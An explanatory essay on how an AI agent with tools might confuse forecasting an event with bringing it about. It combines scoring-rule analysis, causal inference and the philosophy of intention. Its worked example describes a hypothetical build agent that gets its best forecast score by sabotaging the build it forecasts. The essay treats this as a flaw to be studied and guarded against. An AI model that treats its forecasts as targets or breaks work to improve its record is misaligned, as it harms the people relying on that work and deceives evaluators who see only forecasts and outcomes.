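# Forecasting Versus Outcome Control in an AI's Own Reasoning

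## Forecasting an event and being able to change it

An AI system that is asked to forecast an event can often also influence it. For example, a language model with access to a company's code can estimate whether tonight's tests will pass, and it can also edit the code being tested. Forecasting means using evidence to estimate the probability of a future event, while outcome control means acting to make the event happen or prevent it. The two are easy to confuse because they draw on much the same knowledge of how the world works, and some AI safety researchers study how a system can keep "this will happen" separate from "I will make this happen" in its own reasoning.

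*The Case for Scientist AI*, an essay from LawZero, the non-profit laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, imagines a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and is also trying to predict what will happen. The player could make an accurate forecast by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. This would be plainly wrong, but a record of forecasts and results would not reveal it. LawZero attributes the bad incentive to the player's ability to influence the outcome being predicted. A spectator who makes the same forecast cannot influence the game, and can only be right by judging the teams well or by luck.

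### Agents that forecast

An agent is a system that chooses actions affecting its surroundings. In current AI it is usually a language model connected to tools. An affordance is an action open to the agent in its situation, such as sending a message or editing a file. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier statement of the research programme behind the footballer essay, treats affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness as the three "pillars" of agency. All three come in degrees. In that paper, goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier that simply fits the frequencies in its data has no preference, but it gains one if its designer artificially doubles the weight on one class. A disinterested forecaster should not prefer any of the possible outcomes,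 including the one it has just forecast.

Whether a forecasting program counts as an agent is a matter of degree. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines forecasting as assigning a probability to something not yet observed, using only information available before the forecast. At the low end of the paper's scale, a model reads a question and outputs a probability. Further up, it repeatedly picks an action, sees the result and updates its working notes until it commits to a probability. The actions can include searches, calls to other software and delegation. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecaster that takes up to ten such steps. At each step it can search the web, open a page, query a data source or submit its answer.

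Nearly everything on that menu gathers information about the world. If the same loop is given a tool that can change the world, the forecaster is in the footballer's position, able to influence the event it is forecasting. The formal loop in Xu and colleagues has no term for this influence, because its actions change only the system's notes and the event occurs later, unaffected by them.

Many of these models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A line such as "the build will fail tonight" could be an estimate or the first step of a plan, and the wording may not show which. Xu and colleagues caution that a coherent chain of thought isn't necessarily faithful reasoning, since the conclusion may not follow from the steps before it.

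### What a score can and cannot reward

The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

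The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability as they see it. The proof takes one line. Let p be the probability of the event and q the forecast. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is the penalty for reporting something other than p, and it is zero when q = p. The second term, p(1 − p), is the penalty for the event's own uncertainty and does not depend on the forecast. It is highest, at 0.25, for a coin flip and is zero when the event is certain or impossible.

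That holds only while p is fixed. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that the usual case for proper scoring assumes that predictions cannot influence outcomes, and it studies forecasts that influence outcomes by being published. An agent with tools can change p more directly, by acting on the world. It can then change the second term too, and its score improves as p approaches either 0 or 1.

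### Seeing the needle fall and pushing it down

One event can predict another without causing it, so bringing about the first may not bring about the second. *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses the standard example of a barometer. Low air pressure lowers the needle and also brings storms, so a falling needle is good evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down does not affect the weather. If an experimenter set the needle at random, its correlation with storms would disappear, which would show that the needle does not cause them.

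The entry adds a complication that matters for agents, which is that a deliberate choice isn't enough to reveal what causes what. Suppose the experimenter looks at the air pressure first and sets the dial to match. The needle still predicts storms, even though a person is freely choosing where to move it. To reveal causation, the change has to be what philosophers and statisticians call an intervention, meaning it can affect the outcome only through the thing changed. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(E | a) is the probability of event E given that one observes action a, and P(E | do(a)) is its probability if something sets a from outside.

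An agent's own history can mislead in the same way. If the agent only repairs builds that are already in terrible shape, its logs may show that the builds it repaired fail more often than those it left alone. Someone using those logs to decide what to do would conclude that repairs do harm. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point about politics in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). He notes that a Democratic win might well predict a bad economy because a bad economy helped the Democrats win, so a voter can't learn from that prediction what effect the vote would have.

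### Three forecasts for one build

Take a software build, the automated job that assembles a program and runs its tests. Somebody asks an agent whether tonight's build will pass. Left alone, it passes with probability 0.6. If the agent repairs a fault it has noticed, the probability is 0.95. On nights like this one the agent makes the repair half the time, regardless of how sound the rest of the code is. (The numbers are invented.)

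The agent can honestly give three different probabilities of a pass. The no-action forecast is the probability if the agent does not interfere, 0.6. The action-conditional forecast is the probability if the agent takes a given action, such as P(pass | do(repair)) = 0.95. There is one of these for every action available to the agent, including harmful ones. If the agent can delete a file that the build needs, P(pass | do(delete)) = 0. The overall forecast accounts for what the agent is likely to do. If it is equally likely to repair or not interfere, the probability of a pass is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.775.

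A customer who is waiting for the release and has no say in the repair needs only the 0.775 forecast. A manager deciding whether to authorise the repair needs to compare 0.6 with 0.95. It would be a mistake for the manager to hear 0.775, decide that the odds are good enough and tell the agent to stand down, because that would lower the probability to 0.6.

*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) discusses QRISK3, a calculator for a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Its developers began with people who were not taking statins and then ignored whether those people started taking them later. The forecast therefore includes the effect of the usual amount of treatment, which makes it lower than the risk of someone who will never get treatment. A doctor who reads it as the untreated risk will undertreat. Van Geloven and colleagues argue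 that the decision to start a treatment calls for the untreated risk, even though it is the hardest figure to estimate, because it describes a situation nobody observed and rests on strong assumptions about why some patients got the drug and others didn't.

Now score the build agent. Each row assumes that it reports the correct probability for its situation.

| What the agent does | Forecast of a pass | Expected Brier score |
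|---|---|---|
| Leaves the build alone | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Has not settled whether to repair | 0.775 | about 0.174 |
| Repairs the build | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| Breaks the build | 0 | 0 |

Every forecast in the table is honest, yet the agent gets its best score by sabotaging the build. This result doesn't depend much on the particular numbers. Breaking the build scores better than repairing it whenever the breakage is more reliable than the repair, and it is usually much easier to make a program certain to fail than certain to work. An evaluator who sees only forecasts and outcomes cannot tell an agent with excellent judgement from one that controls the outcomes. The same is true in the repair row. Repair is more welcome than sabotage, but the agent's score still improved because the build changed, not because the agent understood it better.

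Economists and computer scientists studied this problem before it arose for language models. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) observe that an in-house prediction market on whether a product will ship may reward employees for sabotaging the product. They identify the proper scoring rules that avoid such incentives, and find that removing these incentives with n participants requires the organisation to pay, in the worst case, on the order of n times as much as under a mechanism that ignores the problem.

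### What it means to keep the two apart

As a working definition, forecasting is separate from control when the agent can give each of the three forecasts on request without passing one off as another, and when making a forecast gives it no reason to act. After saying that the build will probably fail, for example, the agent is no more inclined to break it or leave a fault in place than if nobody had asked for a forecast.

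The first part is a skill and the second depends on motive, and an agent can have either without the other. The footballer may know how Brazil would do in an honest game and still want to change the result. An agent with no urge to interfere may still answer 0.775 when the manager needed 0.6.

Forecasts can still properly influence action, since planning consists largely of comparing forecasts for different actions. If a developer tells the agent to get the build through, the agent should notice that the build has a 0.95 chance of passing with the repair and 0.6 without it, and make the repair. The developer set the goal, and the forecasts only helped the agent choose the means. The fault occurs when someone asks only for an estimate and the agent treats the estimated outcome as a target. By this definition, an unrequested repair can also be a fault if the agent makes it to improve its forecasting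 record. If the agent has standing instructions to fix what it finds, those instructions justify the repair, and the forecast gives no additional reason for it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, draw a closely related distinction between honestly predicting what agents and actions will bring about and being an agent that predicts in order to influence. Their proposed system may forecast the effects of its own answers, treating each answer as an intervention, but it must have no stake in those effects. They hope to ensure this through consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a model's deployed outputs never enter the training signal. Their distinction mainly concerns influence through the prediction itself, whereas the footballer influences the outcome by playing, and an agent with tools can do both.

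### Why the question is practical now

Until recently, AI forecasts were too poor for much to depend on them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20 points per question. Individual professionals still took the top four places on the combined leaderboard. On a separate benchmark, current systems probably match people with exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

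Alexander estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude trail the specialised forecasting systems by only about six months. Developers also give these models access to code, email and company data and let them act. A firm that asks its coding agent whether a release will ship on time is asking a strong forecaster that can also affect when the release ships.

The contest results provide little evidence about whether a bot can separate its no-action forecast from its overall forecast. A bot has practically no influence on an election or a share price, so the two forecasts are the same number. Conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") require something closer to that skill. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because the systems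 did not fully understand what was being asked. Experts there expected gradual improvement, and in November 2026 still thought the systems were behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions. To measure causal forecasts as well, the institute is turning to Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, where a researcher can reload a saved game, change exactly one thing and watch what follows.

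## How a prediction differs from an intention

"I am going to be sick" is usually a prediction, while "I am going to take a walk" usually expresses an intention. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared these sentences in *Intention* (1957) because they have the same grammar. She then gave an example that could be either, where the listener can't tell which from the words alone. A student who says "I am going to fail in this exam" may be judging their chances. But if a friend protests that the student can't be that bad at the subject, the student may explain that they intend to fail.

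Anscombe's test is to ask "Why?" and see what kind of answer fits. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, works through the example of a student who says they are going to fail an exam. If the student answers that they have failed every other exam in the class, that is evidence that they will fail, so the sentence was a prediction. If they answer that they want to annoy their parents, that is a reason for failing but not, on the face of it, evidence of anything, so the sentence expressed an intention. The question can apply even when the agent has no reason. "No particular reason" is a good answer from someone who is going for a walk, but a strange one from someone who is about to be sick.

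The wording of the answer can still mislead. Speaks notes that "because I always do what I want" sounds like evidence, but it supports the prediction only if the student already intends to fail. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing* (2018), add that the same fact can support either a prediction or an intention. One student may expect to fail a hard exam because the difficulty makes failure likely, while another may decide to fail it to prove a point, taking the difficulty to make failure worthwhile. A reason in a language model's chain of thought could be just as ambiguous. "These tests are unreliable" might support an estimate that the build will fail, or a decision to break it so that somebody fixes the tests.

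### The shopper and the detective

In another of Anscombe's examples, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists end up the same. Suppose the shopper's list says butter but he buys margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and he can't fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. If the detective's record also says butter, that mistake is in the record, and the detective should correct it.

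Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A prediction should fit the world, whereas someone with an intention should make the world fit it. Not every failed intention is a failure of action, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) limits Anscombe's point to failures that don't come from a false belief about the means or about what is possible. For example, someone who sets off for the beach without knowing that the only bridge is closed has also misjudged the facts.

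A footballer who throws a game to make a forecast come true is like a detective who, while listing what a shopper buys, writes "butter" by mistake and then slips some butter into the shopper's basket to make the list correct.

### Is an intention a kind of belief?

Direction of fit makes predictions and intentions look like different kinds of mental state, but many philosophers accept cognitivism about intention, the view that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Weak cognitivists hold that the intention requires this belief, while strong cognitivists hold that the intention is the belief. Noncognitivists deny both. The best known of them, Michael Bratman, treats an intention as a commitment that one doesn't keep reconsidering and that shapes one's further plans.

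David Velleman proposed an influential version of the strong view. He argued that an intention is an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment, held by someone who wants it fulfilled and understands that it works this way. On his account, people have a general desire for self-knowledge, which includes knowing what they are doing, so someone who expects to take a walk has a motive to take it. Bratman replied that this account is too broad, because someone who expects to trip over a step or mispronounce a word would also have a motive to do so. This is a good objection to Velleman's account of people, who don't generally try to confirm their embarrassing expectations, but a forecasting agent that treats its estimates as targets would try to confirm even expectations like these.

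In Kieran Setiya's version, an intention is a belief about what one is doing or will do, and this belief can guide and motivate the action without a desire for self-knowledge. He has also allowed that someone who intends to act may lack full belief and only be more confident of acting than they would otherwise have been.

Marušić and Schwenkler defend the strong view that to intend to do something is simply to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. Practical reasoning, in their sense, presents an action as a good means to an end or as worth doing for its own sake. The student who says "I am going to fail" therefore expresses a belief whether predicting failure or intending it, but the prediction rests on evidence and the intention on what makes failing attractive. In Velleman's terms, the prediction is meant to reflect the truth and the intention to create it.

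One of Marušić and Schwenkler's arguments starts from how people answer questions about their own future. A friend who wants to share a hotel room asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding. She is asking about a future fact, so his answer should state a belief. Yet he reaches that answer by thinking about the cost, his obligations and whether he would enjoy himself. If the belief were separate from the decision, he would need another step, from "I have decided to go" to "I will go", and that step would depend on how reliably he carries out his decisions. People don't normally take this step. Marušić and Schwenkler's explanation is that Daniel already formed the belief in deciding to go.

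A second argument concerns the way people express intentions:

1. To assert something is to express a belief in it.
2. People ordinarily express an intention by asserting that they will do the thing, as in "I'll be at the party."
3. The simplest explanation of why one assertion expresses both the belief and the intention is that they are the same state.

The last argument is about planning. If Petra intends to visit Paris in February, she will plan to see her friends there and not in New York. If she only wants to be in Paris, however badly, it is reasonable for her not to make those plans. Her plans make sense if she believes she will be there, but would be puzzling if she considered it an open question.

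Levy's *Why Cognitivism?* (2018) offers other explanations for much of this. People use "I am going to" for attitudes that involve no belief. An unprepared student may say "I'm going to pass" out of hope, and a five-year-old may announce a future as prime minister. When someone asserts an intention, the listener may only be inferring the belief from conversational conventions. A speaker can cancel such an inference, so "I intend to scale this mountain, but I suspect I might not make it" sounds sensible. By contrast, "It is raining, but I don't believe it is raining" is absurd both to say and to think. Levy argues that if intending required belief, it would be just as absurd to intend the climb while doubting that one will manage it. Petra's friends can still rely on what she tells them when they plan, and she can make at least tentative plans if she thinks she has a reasonable chance of getting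 there.

Levy claims to have shown only that nobody has given a good enough reason to accept cognitivism, not to have refuted it. This is still a serious criticism, because Marušić and Schwenkler present all three of their arguments as inferences to the best explanation, which are much weaker when a rival explanation does about as well. Their argument from Daniel's wedding holds up better than the other two, since Levy's points about conversation don't explain why Daniel settles a factual question without looking at the evidence.

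### Intending to do what one may not do

Bratman's best-known counterexample is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home. The cyclist tends to go into "automatic pilot" while riding and, on reflection, has no idea whether they will stop. This looks like an intention without the matching belief. Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies and doubts that the pressure is reaching the last sheet. If he is making ten copies, he is doing so intentionally, but he doesn't believe that he is making them.

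Some of these people may be described as intending only to try, but that doesn't fit the cyclist. As Richard Holton pointed out, stopping at the bookstore takes no special effort. And a cyclist who forgets to stop won't have tried to stop, either.

Marušić and Schwenkler reply that intentions can be partial in the same ways as beliefs. Some are weak, as when Annie intends to go to a party but may end up watching Netflix. Her belief that she will go is exactly as weak as her intention. Other intentions are firm but have unstated conditions. Petra firmly intends to fly to Paris if the airline isn't on strike, and she just as firmly believes that she will fly if it isn't. The cyclist intends to stop unless their attention lapses, and believes they will stop on the same condition.

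The condition in "I'll stop unless I forget" keeps the intention consistent with the cyclist's beliefs, but it leaves out how likely the cyclist is to forget. A friend who is waiting for the book needs that probability to forecast whether the cyclist will stop.

In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* (2020), Clark says that a person can answer the question "Will I do it?" in two ways. They give a receptive answer by trying to find out what is true, and a directive answer by deciding what they will do. His example is Maggie Fitzgerald, a fictional boxer. She may judge from her record against an opponent that she will go down in the third round. Or she may decide that she will go down in the third round because a gambler has offered her money to lose. One person can give both kinds of answer at once, and the answers needn't agree. For example, someone's directive answer can be "yes" while their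 receptive answer is "I don't know."

Clark counts directive answers as beliefs, because someone who gives one and then doesn't act turns out to have been wrong. But he is only a weak cognitivist. He borrows Sarah Paul's case of Anna Karenina, who decides to end her affair although her passion makes it certain that she won't even try. According to Clark, Anna believes she will end it but doesn't intend to, because she was never really going to.

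In *Intention as Belief* (2022), Schwenkler replies that Anna's belief was as weak as her intention. If she buys expensive tickets for a getaway with her lover when the chance comes, she can't have firmly believed that the affair was ending. He also uses the closed bridge example against Clark. Someone who has decided to drive to the beach intends to go there, even though they never had a real prospect of arriving. The disagreement about Anna depends on whether a readiness to act is part of believing something. If it is, her belief can't be firmer than her intention, but it can be if a sincere and confident "I will" is enough for belief.

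### The charge of wishful thinking

Sarah Paul raised the worry against Setiya, in *Intention, Belief, and Wishful Thinking* (2009), that even if intentions are beliefs, they may be unjustified. Normally a belief should rest on evidence. On the cognitivist account, though, a person comes to believe "I will take a walk" because a walk seems worth taking, before there is enough evidence that the walk will happen. Believing something because one would like it to be true is ordinarily called wishful thinking.

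Cognitivists have several accounts of what justifies an agent's belief that they will act. Velleman argued that the evidence arrives with the belief, because someone who forms an intention is immediately aware of it and inclined to act on it, which gives them good grounds for expecting the action. Setiya wanted a justification that is available in advance, and found it in knowing how to perform the action. Marušić and Schwenkler reject the demand for prior evidence. They argue that when a matter is up to the agent, there is no independent fact for the agent's belief to reflect. They also deny that a belief's being useful or pleasant is ever a good reason to hold it. On their view, an agent can believe they will take a walk because the walk is worth taking, and then go and take it, but nobody can make it rain by deciding that rain would be worthwhile.

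These answers work well for a walk that starts in the next minute but are weaker for one planned for next month, because knowing how to do something doesn't stop anyone from forgetting or changing their mind. Levy makes this point against Velleman and Setiya, who want the belief to amount to knowledge. Marušić and Schwenkler concede part of it in *Agency and Evidence*, where they compare the agent to someone who does a long calculation by hand. The result may be correct, but a person with evidence that they often make mistakes in such calculations doesn't know that it is. In the same way, a real chance of failing to follow through can prevent agents from knowing that they will do what they decided, even if the decision was good.

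### Promises, side effects and weak wills

Marušić and Schwenkler test their account on a runner who wants to enter a marathon. A lottery assigns the starting places, and the runner has an 80 per cent chance of getting one. If the runner gets a place and has no bad luck, the chance that they will run is also 80 per cent. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both events and, barring bad luck, would put the runner's overall chance of running at 64 per cent.

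The runner can't treat the two uncertainties alike. It makes sense to decide "I'll run if I get a place", but not "I'll run if I run." On the paper's account, it is also incoherent to conclude "I will run, though there is a 20 per cent chance that I won't." (Decision theorists disagree about whether agents can assign probabilities to their own options.) The runner should still take the difficulty seriously, by asking whether the race is worth the effort and what would help. Sensible responses include joining a training group and watching *Chariots of Fire* the week before.

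Suppose the runner promises a charity to run. On this account, the promise can be sincere even if the odds are poor, because people can have excellent reasons to do something very hard. Only evidence that the act is impossible obliges them to give up or weaken their belief that they will do it. But the charity also has to plan a budget, and for that it needs the bookmaker's estimate. Marušić and Schwenkler regard predicting your own free actions as a form of what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, because it treats something you could decide as already fixed. That may be a fair criticism of a runner who uses the odds as an excuse, but it is a poor rule for an agent that has to give other people overall forecasts, since those include its own likely behaviour.

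Side effects pose a different kind of problem for strong cognitivists, who hold that intentions are beliefs. Petra believes that she will fly to Paris and that her flight will contribute to global warming, but she intends only the flight. Strong cognitivists must explain why only the first belief is an intention, and Bratman thought they couldn't. Marušić and Schwenkler answer that the belief about Paris belongs to Petra's chain of means and ends, while the belief about warming rests on evidence about what planes do. Anscombe provides a test, because someone can't claim to be doing one thing in order to achieve another after admitting that the first won't lead to the second. Petra would have no reason to board if she learned that the plane wasn't going to Paris, but she would still board if she learned that it ran on perfectly clean fuel.

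Not intending a result doesn't always excuse the person who brings it about. The Stanford entry discusses a man who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisoned. The entry concludes that he poisons the people inside intentionally, even though their deaths are not part of his plan. Similarly, an agent that makes a change knowing it will break the build can't defend itself by saying it only predicted the breakage.

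Weakness of will produces the opposite case, in which someone predicts their own behaviour without intending it. Clark describes an employee who longs to tell off a badly behaved boss but needs the job and has no plan to do it. The employee knows from experience that such self-control doesn't last, and concludes that the outburst will happen eventually. This conclusion is still only a prediction, even though the evidence for it is the employee's own desire. In Anscombe's more extreme case, a man is as certain as he can be that he will break down under torture, but he is determined not to. Marušić and Schwenkler could say that he intends to stay silent as long as he controls what he does. Clark can accept both the man's prediction and his intention without qualifying either, which seems closer to how someone in that position would describe it.

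### Betting on an outcome and backing a project

Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that runs reasoning workshops, draws a similar distinction from everyday speech. She asked volunteers to write down something they believed, expecting predictions, and they wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment". She first thought they were confused, but later decided that "believing in" something is a useful attitude in its own right, with different rules from believing that something will happen.

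Salamon compares a belief to a bet on an outcome that the belief doesn't affect. She compares "believing in" something to backing a project on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where the backers help determine whether it goes ahead. In her sense, someone who believes in a project expects good returns from putting resources into it. The value of the outcome is a proper reason to back a bakery, but it is irrelevant to a bet on whether it will snow tomorrow. The bakery's owner can be deeply committed to it and still not be particularly surprised if it fails.

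Her most practical example is a difficult email. She might "believe in" finishing it in three hours, because a target helps her decide how long to spend on each sentence. She would still predict a longer time, since many things could delay her and almost nothing could make her finish early. Both numbers are useful, but it would be a mistake to give the target to a colleague who asked for the prediction.

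Unlike the cognitivists, Salamon doesn't require people to believe they will succeed, which puts her closer to Bratman. Backing a project still depends on an action-conditional forecast, a prediction of what will follow if one makes the effort. She distinguishes honest backing from deception by asking whether a statement would still have its intended effect on listeners who could see how the speaker arrived at it. By this test, a chief executive's enthusiasm for a sound plan should count as honest and an inflated sales forecast as deceptive.

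The evidence that people can keep the two attitudes apart is mostly her own experience. She reports that she needed about 20 hours of practice at difficult games before she could try wholeheartedly to win while expecting to lose. Some readers connected her idea with active inference, a theory in which predicting and steering are a single process in the brain. Under that theory, the two would be harder to separate cleanly.

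### Where each view draws the line

For noncognitivists such as Bratman, a forecast and an intention are different kinds of state, and an agent can have either one without the other. An agent that keeps them separate needs a reason to move from one to the other. On Clark's view, the agent can give two answers to the same question, one a forecast and the other an intention, so a user who asks whether a build will pass should make clear which they want. Velleman's account is the least reassuring of the three, because an agent built on his model would have a standing motive to make its expectations about itself come true.

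On strong cognitivism, predictions and intentions are both beliefs, and they differ in their grounds. Suppose a researcher could establish, by looking inside an agent, that it believes the build will fail tonight. To tell whether the agent was predicting the failure or planning it, the researcher would also have to find out what the belief rests on. Marušić and Schwenkler describe a difference that could help. Someone who has merely predicted an event must revise the prediction when given good evidence against it, while someone who intends the event may treat the same evidence as an obstacle and look for a way around it. For example, if a developer says that the fault is gone, an agent that was only forecasting should raise its estimate that the build will pass, whereas one that intended the failure may start looking for something else to break.

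## Whether an agent can forecast a choice it is still making

The overall forecast for the software build, 0.775, depended on a 0.5 chance that the agent would make the repair. Someone else could estimate that chance from the agent's logs. But the agent may still be deciding whether to make the repair, and then the figure is, for the agent, an act credence, the probability it gives to performing an act it is still deciding on. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that act credences have no role in rational choice. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. If they are right, an agent that hasn't made up its mind can't give an overall forecast of anything that depends on its decision.

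An example in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) makes the idea attractive. A friend with a windfall says he will gamble the money away. He agrees that there are better uses for it, but says he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. His evidence may be excellent, but he still seems to have gone wrong, because he is speculating about something he could simply decide. Spohn and Levi's claim is more technical than this complaint about the friend's attitude, and much of their case concerns the purpose of probabilities.

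### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates two versions of the claim that an agent can't forecast a choice it is still making. The weak thesis is that an agent doesn't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1 while it is choosing, and the strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all. A diner who is still choosing between red and white wine, but is 70 per cent confident of ordering red, satisfies the weak thesis but not the strong one.

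Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, objects to this wording of the weak thesis. An agent can be certain that it will choose exactly one of its options, so it can give at least one claim about its choice a probability of 1. Levi also distinguishes a probability of 0 from impossibility. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that the share of heads won't settle at one half is 0, but that outcome is still logically possible. His own weak thesis requires only that the agent treat every option as a serious possibility, meaning that the agent's full beliefs don't rule it out. He also accepts the strong thesis, except that he allows the agent to be trivially certain that it will choose something.

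Neither thesis applies to onlookers, who can forecast the agent's choice as they like. Levi also lets agents assign probabilities to choices they will face later. The strong thesis still has wide effects, because other forecasts can give an act credence away. If an event E depends on an act A, Rabinowicz notes, the probability of the act follows from three other probabilities:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)].

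For the build, this is (0.775 − 0.6) / (0.95 − 0.6) = 0.5. An agent that states its overall forecast and its forecasts with and without the repair has in effect stated how likely it is to make the repair. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On the strong thesis, he can't have a credence that she will worry until he has chosen. Hájek considers this a reason to reject the thesis, though he admits that its defenders can accept the consequence.

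### Bets on one's own choice

Many decision theorists measure credences by betting behaviour. Suppose an agent would pay at most 90 for a bet that returns 200 if it rains, and would sell the same bet for no less than 90. Its betting rate is 90/200, or 0.45, and that is its credence in rain. The rate should be the same for any moderate stake.

Now suppose the bet is on the agent's own choice. Option A is worth 10 to the agent and option B is worth 9, in the same units as the bet. The bet costs C and pays S if the agent does B. If the agent declines the bet, it does A and gets 10. If it buys the bet and does B, it gets 9 + S − C. It will therefore buy the bet whenever C is less than S − 1, because it then gets more than 10.

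| Stake S | Highest price | Betting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.99 |

The agent's leaning towards B is the same in every row, but the rate climbs from 0.5 to 0.99 because it depends on the stake rather than on a probability. We can infer from the prices only that the agent prefers A to B by 1. In Rabinowicz's reconstruction, the core of Spohn's betting argument is that a bet on one's own act is attractive when the net gain, S − C, is large enough to make the act worth doing, regardless of the ratio C/S.

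Levi considers an agent that is choosing between A and B, where A is better, and that can bet on doing A. It should be willing to pay the full stake, since it can do A and collect, so its betting rate for A is 1. If this rate is its credence, it is certain that it will do A, and by the weak thesis B is no longer an option. The rules of rational choice would then have nothing to exclude. Levi thinks such rules must sometimes exclude something the agent could have done, so he gives up act credences.

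Against this, Rabinowicz argues that an agent may want a combination without wanting each part of it. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate together, but shouldn't accelerate if unsure about swerving. Similarly, an agent who doubts they will do A shouldn't pay the full stake for a bet on A. Levi answers that an agent who chooses the bet and the act together can't have such doubts, and that an agent who considers the bet by itself is no longer deliberating about the act.

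Hájek disputes a different step, arguing that a rational agent may be sure it will pick the best option without knowing which option that is, which is why it is deliberating. If an ideally rational agent would see the answer immediately, it never deliberates, and the thesis becomes "rationality crowds out deliberation". This seems the better reply for real agents, since people and computer programs need time to work out which option is best.

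Rabinowicz accepts Spohn's premise that a bet can't measure an act credence, because offering the bet changes how likely the act is. He concludes that credences can differ from betting rates, not that act credences don't exist. Hájek shows that the same problem arises for events we don't choose. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it.

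Rabinowicz also designs an arrangement that avoids the problem in principle. The agent commits to a bet on A with price C and stake S without knowing whether it will have to buy the bet or sell it, so it gains no motive to do A or to avoid it. Buying is worth P(A)S − C on average, and selling is worth C − P(A)S. A cautious agent that looks at the worse of the two will accept only if both are zero, which happens when C/S equals P(A). With a credence of 0.3 and a stake of 10, the only acceptable price is 3. Rabinowicz admits that real agents would rarely be so completely ignorant of which side they will get, and that an agent following Levi's own rule for choosing under uncertainty would refuse the bet.

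The strength of the betting argument therefore depends on what a credence is. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) use Frank Ramsey's definition from the 1920s, which defines credences by the gambles an agent would choose. They picture his method as a bank of switches. The agent sets each switch to accept or decline a gamble, and the settings reveal what the agent believes. A gamble on how the agent will set one of these switches only adds a reward for setting it a certain way, so on Ramsey's definition there are no act credences. Someone who takes a credence to be a state of confidence that usually, but not always, shows up in bets can accept this reasoning and still hold that act credences exist.

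### Whether act credences do any work

Spohn also made a simpler argument: an agent chooses the act it likes best, however probable that act is, so its credences about its own acts play no role in the choice. Levi calls these credences a "useless epiphenomenon" as far as deliberation is concerned. The build agent, for example, decides whether to make the repair by comparing 0.95 with 0.6, and the chance that it will make the repair is not part of the comparison.

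Rabinowicz replies that act credences can be idle without being harmful. An agent may have had good evidence yesterday about what it would choose today, and starting to deliberate doesn't undermine that evidence. Act credences may even help, since an agent can save time by not thinking hard about an unattractive option it will almost certainly reject. Spohn answered in correspondence that this concerns the process of deliberating, which decision theory doesn't try to describe.

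Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, concedes that an agent's beliefs about its own acts never justify an act, but thinks they help cause it. An agent can't see itself as free to do A unless it believes that deciding to do A will bring A about, and it can't reach a decision without beliefs about what it is deciding. These beliefs are self-fulfilling, much as they are in the cognitivist accounts of intention.

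Hájek thinks credences mainly serve to record uncertainty, whether or not anyone acts on them. A diner who is still choosing can judge that ordering red wine is more likely than ordering red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than ordering a shot of petrol. If one of two universities competing for a job candidate raises its offer by $10,000, the candidate can reasonably think that accepting it has become more likely, even before deciding. Huw Price had argued that agents have no evidence about their choice from their own perspective. Hájek answers that they can use their past choices as evidence, as onlookers can, and can also notice which way they are leaning.

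Spohn's argument is persuasive about choosing, but an agent that makes forecasts for other people, such as the customer waiting for the release, can also use the probability of its own choice in those forecasts.

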